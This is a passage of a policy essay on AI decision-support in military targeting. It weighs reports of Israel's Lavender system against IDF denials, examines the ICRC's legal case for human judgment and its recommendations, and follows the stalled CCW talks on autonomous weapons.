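Other factors make 3,700 a poor estimate of deaths. The army did not attack everyone on the list, and checking that targets were men would have removed some errors. But the officers said that the army preferred to bomb suspects at home, usually at night, so a single mistake could kill a whole family.

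### The IDF's denials

The IDF rejects most of this. In a statement reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In a longer explanation, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst must independently examine every suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. Like those who argue that AI allows more patient decisions, it says the tools free people to concentrate on assessment and verification.

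One part of the denial is hard to reconcile with footage of a 2023 lecture obtained by +972 Magazine. In it, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that ranks people by their similarity to known militants, with staff setting the threshold for attack. This sounds much like software that predicts whether somebody is a militant, though he may have been describing a different system, and he stressed that people make the final decisions.

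Elliott thinks the two accounts are mostly compatible. In his view, the IDF describes what the tools are for and how the process is supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks of a war that began with a massacre. His explanation seems the most likely, although Cox objected that it relies too heavily on anonymous sources. Cox thought it equally reasonable to conclude from the facts that the army used technology to follow the law more closely. The IDF could settle much of the disagreement by publishing how long its analysts spent on each target.

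Human Rights Watch (2024) is more critical. It found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Noah Sylvia, a researcher at the British defence think tank RUSI, changed his mind after the reports on Lavender came out. In *Israel's Targeting AI*, RUSI had taken the view that AI probably sorted intelligence while people created the targets. Sylvia later concluded in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that Israel had used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it. He still called the facts contentious, and he thought that using machines to sift more intelligence could reduce unintended deaths if the system were reliable.

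Sylvia blames any failures entirely on human choices, which makes Gaza an awkward test of an argument about speed. The officers told +972 Magazine that the army had decided to treat every Hamas fighter as a target regardless of rank, to use unguided bombs on junior fighters, and to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter. The IDF says that it assesses every strike individually and that most of its munitions are precision-guided. If the officers are right, a great many civilians would still have died even if the target list had contained no errors and someone had spent an hour checking each name.

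Their account does include one kind of failure that more time would probably have prevented. On several occasions, they said, the army bombed a house at night without checking in real time whether the man it was looking for was there, and he was not.

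## The ICRC's legal case for human judgment

Stewart and Hinds conclude that AI decision-support systems "should inform but cannot displace human judgment" in decisions that endanger people's lives and dignity in war. Their other arguments are largely about mistakes, so better software would weaken them. This argument concerns who makes the decision, so it would apply even to software that was nearly always right. If an officer in Gaza really did spend 20 seconds checking each name, those checks would be unacceptable under this argument even if every name on the list had been correct.

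Their post doesn't lay its argument out in steps, but the argument seems to need three premises: the duties of IHL bind people, not machines; meeting those duties requires assessing the particular situation; and a person who approves an output without being able to examine it has not made that assessment. The third is only implicit in the post. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on artificial intelligence*, dated April 2025, comes closer to stating it, where the ICRC warns that someone who launches an attack based solely on a system's output is in effect a "human rubber stamp".

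### Who has to obey the law

Hardly anyone disputes that the law binds people. Stewart and Hinds quote the US Law of War Manual ("it is persons who must comply with the law of war") and China's ethical norms for AI, which make humans ultimately responsible. Since the United States and China both accept this principle, it probably does not restrict either of them very much.

Under the Manual's sentence, a commander who bombs a clinic cannot blame the software that identified it as a barracks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar point in November 2026, when he warned against letting AI become a "convenient alibi". But a person can be responsible for a decision without having thought about it. A commander who approves 200 outputs a day without reading them is still answerable for all 200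 attacks. A defender of heavy automation could even use the Manual's sentence to argue that software need not understand proportionality as long as a person answers for the result.

Stewart and Hinds add that states have widely recognised the need for human judgment, but the recognition they cite concerns autonomous weapons. A government can object to a weapon that picks its own targets and still accept an officer approving a list of targets generated by a computer.

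The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out certain technical tasks, and notes that some states already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, as one source of information for a commander weighing proportionality. Estimating that ten residents of the apartment block would die is such a task, but deciding that ten deaths would not be excessive is a legal determination, and so, in the ICRC's view, is deciding that the block is a military objective. The fact that the law binds people does not explain why the commander can't adopt the computer's answers to those questions too.

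### Whether results should decide

Proportionality best shows why a person has to assess each situation. Software might estimate civilian deaths well, but the military advantage depends on what the attacking army intends to do next. Destroying a headquarters may bring a large advantage the night before an offensive, but very little if the army is about to leave the city. The software can take account of the army's plans only if someone has entered them and kept them up to date.

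A fixed limit on civilian deaths, like the 15 or 20 per junior fighter that Israeli officers described in Gaza, cannot establish that an attack just below it is proportionate, because the limit is set without considering what that attack would achieve. Such a limit can still be useful if attacks expected to exceed it go to a more senior officer.

One objection is that the choice between human judgment and software should depend on results. Suppose that in 100 attacks, planners working alone would kill 200 civilians, and planners who simply followed the software would kill 150. Article 57 requires all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise civilian deaths, so following the software looks like the better precaution. The ICRC can't easily dismiss this objection, because it describes its own work on weapons as "effects-based", meaning it considers what a weapon does, or foreseeably would do,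 to people.

The best reply is that the law applies to each attack, not to the average. If one of the 100 attacks would kill 30 residents to destroy a store of spare tyres, it is almost certainly unlawful, however good the software's record is. A commander who refuses that attack and follows the software in the other 99 cases brings the total down to 120. The objection therefore supports using the software, but it doesn't show that people should stop judging attacks.

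This reply depends on officers overruling the software in the right cases. If they also ignored its warnings and carried out four more attacks that killed 15 people each, the total would rise to 180, 30 more than without human judgment. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* made this kind of mistake. The ICRC argues that human judgment reduces humanitarian risks, addresses ethical concerns and helps to ensure compliance with IHL. Evidence that officers usually made things worse would undermine the claim about risks. The ICRC could still appeal to ethics and existing law, but it would be defending a rule that increased civilian deaths, an uncomfortable position for a humanitarian organisation.

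Evidence of that quality would be hard to get. An army that destroys a building may never learn who was inside, and it can't rerun the attack without the software. Good results also go out of date quickly. The ICRC points out that training data can lose their value once a war starts and each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. In the ICRC's *UN Security Council* statement, its chief legal officer, Cordula Droege, said that the organisation's delegates had seen first-hand the actual results of new weapons, rather than those that developers and users claimed or hoped for.

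The same lack of evidence should make the ICRC cautious. In its June 2026 questions and answers on military AI, the ICRC says that new military technologies often increase risks instead of making battlefields safer for civilians. This claim about results is stronger than the one Stewart and Hinds made in 2023.

The law's focus on single attacks also has a drawback for protecting civilians. Suppose software cuts civilian deaths per attack from two to one, and the army then carries out 300 attacks instead of 100. Civilian deaths rise from 200 to 300, although every attack may be proportionate. The proportionality rule doesn't limit the number of attacks, so a commander's careful judgment about each one may not prevent this increase.

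### Reliance on staff and instruments

Commanders routinely and lawfully rely on things they cannot fully check. A pilot doesn't take the altimeter apart before a flight, and a general can't question every informant behind an intelligence report. The claim that nobody can properly assess an attack from an output they cannot examine is therefore too strong as it stands, and a defender of AI may reasonably ask why software should be different.

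One difference is that an altimeter does a much simpler job. Engineers can test it against known heights, and a height in metres means the same over every city. A program that labels buildings as headquarters may do well in one place and badly in another, for instance if real targets are as rare as they were for Patriot. Suppose it finds 95% of headquarters and wrongly flags only 1% of other buildings. If half the buildings in the test were headquarters, about 99% of its flags would be correct. In a district of 2,000 buildings with five headquarters, it would flag about 25 buildings, and about 20 of those flags would be wrong. Its error rates would be the same as in the test, but a commander who trusted the 99% figure would be wrong about four times out of five.

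Staff are harder to distinguish from software. A commander can ask an intelligence officer how she knows something, what worries her about the report and what would change her mind. IHL also binds her, and she may face punishment if she is reckless. A language model can answer the same questions, but its answers may not reflect how it reached its conclusion, and nobody can put it on trial. Still, the difference in their explanations is one of degree, because people also give sincere but mistaken accounts of their own reasoning. The analysts in Kabul could have explained why they thought the water containers were explosives.

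A weaker version of the premise holds. A commander needs good reason to trust the software for this kind of target in this place, and some information about the target from another source, but need not understand how the software works. If a patrol saw enemy officers enter the apartment block this morning, the commander can assess the attack without knowing anything about neural networks. Even a perfect understanding of the algorithm would not help much if the commander had only the ranking to go on. The ICRC similarly recommends that users never rely on an AI output as the sole basis for a legal assessment. This allows a good deal of reliance on AI, probably more than the phrase "human judgment" suggests.

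The ICRC's argument for human judgment still applies when a planner has no time to work through a computer's finished plan. Stewart and Hinds link this problem to the duty to verify targets, and cite research suggesting that automated aids can make users less alert and less aware of their surroundings.

### From a principle to sixteen recommendations

The ICRC held the core of this position before Stewart and Hinds wrote. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, a 2019 paper updated in 2021, it called for human control and judgment in tasks and decisions with serious consequences for people's lives. It described AI systems as tools that must "augment human decision-makers, not replace them". The paper dealt with AI in war generally, and Stewart and Hinds applied its principle to the work of a planning staff.

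The ICRC later drew on two expert reports from 2024. One, which it produced with the Geneva Academy, a research institute, found that automation bias is especially strong under stress. The other, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, describes how an error in one system can spread through a whole planning process. In August 2024, Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, published *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*. They asked how to preserve human judgment in legal determinations on the use of force, and proposed limits on how armies design and use AI tools.

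In the 2025 submission the ICRC turned the principle into 16 preliminary recommendations. It does not cite *Algorithms of war*, but it does recommend that armies maintain tactical patience, if necessary by purposely slowing down at certain points. It also repeats the idea of tools that recognise civilians and protective emblems, in almost the same words as the 2023 post. Stewart and Hinds may have influenced the document, or both texts may simply reflect what people at the ICRC already thought. These are its main requests:

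| Stage | What the ICRC asks for |
|---|---|
| Design | Displays that do not overwhelm users and that let them challenge an output; reliable data on the place of use, including where civilians are and how they move; measures against racial, gender, disability and similar bias |
| Testing and legal review | Trials that simulate enemy deception and realistic civilian behaviour; new tests after any change to a system's function or intended use; legal reviews that take automation bias into account |
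| Training | Instruction for every user in how the system works, where it fails and how people come to over-trust it, with continuing exercises in realistic settings |
| Use | Checks against all other reasonably available intelligence; time for deliberation; reviews after operations; suspension of a system with serious problems until developers have fixed and retested it |

Some of this advice would be hard to follow. An army would have to retest a system whenever the supplier updated it. Data on how civilians live in a district are difficult to collect before a war and soon go out of date once people flee.

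The ICRC also wants users to ask first whether they should use AI for a task at all. It says that decision-support systems must never be part of nuclear command and control, and must not generate target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. It extends the principle to detention, where software may help decide whom to hold and for how long. It says authorities should keep direct contact with detainees, partly because this helps them spot problems early.

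The recommendations are weakest where an army would most want to save time. The ICRC says armed forces "should consider" how to maintain tactical patience, but a general staff could satisfy that by discussing it once. The ICRC does not specify how long a check should take or how many outputs an officer may approve in an hour, though a fixed minimum would be crude because a clear case needs less time than a doubtful one.

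An army could instead test whether its officers still exercise judgment by planting false recommendations in exercises, as researchers did with radiologists, and counting how many the officers catch. If the officers approve nearly all the false recommendations, they are not exercising judgment, whatever the army's procedures require. This test would fit the ICRC's requests that developers assess automation bias and that armies review how users responded to the system's outputs. In October 2026 the ICRC published a separate page of questions and answers on decision-support systems.

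### The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to adopt new, binding international rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would ban autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to target people. They would limit how long and over what area other autonomous weapons may operate, and how many times they may strike. They would also keep these weapons away from civilians and restrict them to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks.

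An army could not send such a weapon against the apartment block, but a commander could attack the block with the help of AI analysis, after looking at the evidence. The ICRC treats the two cases differently because the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance what it will strike. For the same reason, the ICRC would ban an autonomous weapon that nobody can explain, but asks developers of decision-support systems only to make them as transparent and explainable as they can.

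This is defensible as long as the commander actually examines the evidence. If an officer approves everything, a ranked list differs little in practice from an autonomous weapon. Stewart meant something close to this when he warned in 2025 that support could become substitution. A treaty confined to autonomous weapons would probably not cover that officer's software. Guyot and Moyes (2026), writing for the organisation Article 36 in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, go further than the ICRC and call on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. As worded, the halt would not apply to software that counts residents or models a blast, which is where AI seems most likely to help civilians.

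States have pursued a treaty through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument, but did not decide what kind of instrument it would be. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported these elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In a working paper that August, the ICRC (2026) urged states to preserve the draft, above all its definition of the weapons.

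The ICRC wanted the November review conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol. The ICRC and the UN jointly called the conference "the clearest path available" towards binding rules (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reported in late October that 163 countries had just voted for a resolution on the subject. It also described a proposal to complete a draft protocol by 2028.

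Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. According to Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, the work will take place in 2027 and 2028, the instrument's legal status remains open, and any one state can veto it.

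Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks states that are serious about one will now have to pursue it elsewhere. The ICRC could support that, since it said in 2025 that it would back a binding treaty in whichever forum states chose. Its public appeals still focus on autonomous weapons. In October, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) called for rules on them. Three days after the conference, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, made a broader appeal at the UN Security Council, saying that no weapon, technology or method of war should take the fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). Guterres told the same meeting that algorithms were reportedly shaping which targets were selected, but the binding instrument he again asked for would cover autonomous weapons.
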